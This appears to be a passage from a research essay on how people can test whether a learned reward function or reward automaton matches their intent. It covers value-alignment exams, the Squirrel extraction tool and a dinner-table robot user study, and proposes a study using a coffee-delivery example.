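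Each question divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary, and only weights on one side pass. An environment with finitely many positions and actions gives a finite list of questions, many of them redundant. Brown and colleagues prove that if w′ passes every question, every policy that is best for the robot is also best for the person.

In one gridworld, the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, -1 for each ordinary cell and -50 for each water cell. Two comparisons are enough to test any robot that meets the assumptions. The first tests whether it prefers going to the goal over crossing more ordinary cells, and the second tests whether it prefers crossing ordinary cells over crossing water.

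The exam can be short because the features are known and only their weights are in doubt. This isn't true of an unknown automaton. The sequences cop and cpo contain the same three labels, so any weighted sum of label counts gives them the same total, but their true scores are 1 and 0. If the automaton's states were the features, the exam would work if the person and the learner agreed on every state and transition and disagreed only about the scores. But after cp the lax hypothesis is in "carrying" and the true automaton is in "ruined", so the two don't share features. A finite test of the transitions needs some limit on the true automaton, as in conformance testing.

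The exam also requires the person to know their own weights. If they don't, the method estimates the weights from their comparisons and builds the exam from these estimates. In a driving simulation with a program as the judge, the best exams classified every reward correctly, one of them with six questions.

In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, the exam reached 72% accuracy. To decide which rewards were truly acceptable, the researchers watched the best trajectory for each reward and accepted the reward if the trajectory looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it doesn't examine situations that a reasonable policy rarely reaches, so the 72% measures how often the exam's verdict matched that of another imperfect test. A person who approves a hypothesis after watching a rollout uses the same procedure.

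### Correcting one page at a time

An early substitute for equivalence queries let people correct a learned automaton's output without seeing the automaton. *Interactive Learning of Node Selecting Tree Transducers* (Carme, Gilleron and colleagues, 2007) presents Squirrel, a browser tool that learns to extract items such as email addresses from web pages. Its hypothesis is an automaton that reads the structure of a page and selects parts of it. Squirrel marks these parts on the page, and the user corrects a wrong or missing mark. The learner then revises its hypothesis and marks the page again. Once the marks are right, the user can open another page or stop, and stopping counts as answering "yes" to an equivalence query. Carme and colleagues warn that the final automaton may fail on pages the user has not seen, especially if those pages are designed differently.

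A simulated user needed an average of 1.9 pages and 4.8 corrections to teach the tool to extract links from Google results, and 6.2 pages and 11.4 corrections for the more varied Yahoo directory. These page counts are too low for a real user, because the simulated user always chose a page that the hypothesis got wrong. A person would also open pages that the hypothesis already gets right, and might stop after a few of them.

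The choice of pages therefore matters. One strategy compares the number of selected items on each page with the page's size and picks the page that deviates most from the general trend. After five pages from the Yahoo directory, a score that is lowered by both wrong and missing items was 98% with this strategy and 82% with pages chosen at random.

A user's correction also shows where the error is, unlike a verdict on a whole page. Someone watching a coffee delivery could similarly pause the replay when the agent steps on the plant. But the trace up to that point, cp, is not yet a counterexample to the lax hypothesis, because both automata give it a score of 0. The scores differ only after the agent enters the office, so the learner would have to use the pause as a hint and ask about continuations of cp.

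Rollouts from a trained agent show the behaviour that the hypothesis rewards most, whereas people write web pages without regard to the hypothesis. Squirrel's user sees unfamiliar pages, but none optimised to score well under a wrong automaton.

### The nearest case with a reward automaton

No published study appears to have asked people to accept or reject a reward automaton by judging an agent trained on it. The closest is a user study in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020). Participants taught a robot to set a dinner table by demonstrating the task and then judging whether the robot's attempts were acceptable. The learner assigned probabilities to many temporal-logic rules and combined these rules in a reward automaton. The rules it learned had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended ones (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92).

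However, the learner used the automaton to plan the attempt whose acceptability was most uncertain, not to test a finished hypothesis. It also assumed that every verdict was correct. In one of the paper's examples, the learner has two candidate rules. Both forbid placing the fork and require the bowl, but the first, which has a probability of 30%, also requires the plate to come before the bowl. Placing the bowl first is therefore acceptable with a probability of 70%, so the person's verdict would be informative. Because both rules forbid the fork, the learner would never plan an attempt that included it, even if the person had no objection to forks. Under the strict hypothesis, early office visits are avoided in the same way.

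*A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) describes another learner that builds a reward automaton from human feedback and observed rewards. People give this feedback as an automaton, so they do not judge rollouts.

Two recent user studies suggest how researchers could test people in this role. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten preference queries per task about a robot that had to keep a mug upright and stay away from a laptop and a person. In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six per task about robots that moved objects on a table or travelled across terrain. In both studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should do, so there was a known reward to compare with the learned one. A few results in *CRED* were outliers, perhaps because some participants didn't follow the instructions.

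The same design would work for the coffee task. Researchers could tell participants the true rule, show them rollouts of agents trained on the lax, second-cup and strict hypotheses, and count how often they approve each agent. Some participants could also see a second trajectory for comparison, and the floor plans could vary in whether the agent's route exposes the error.
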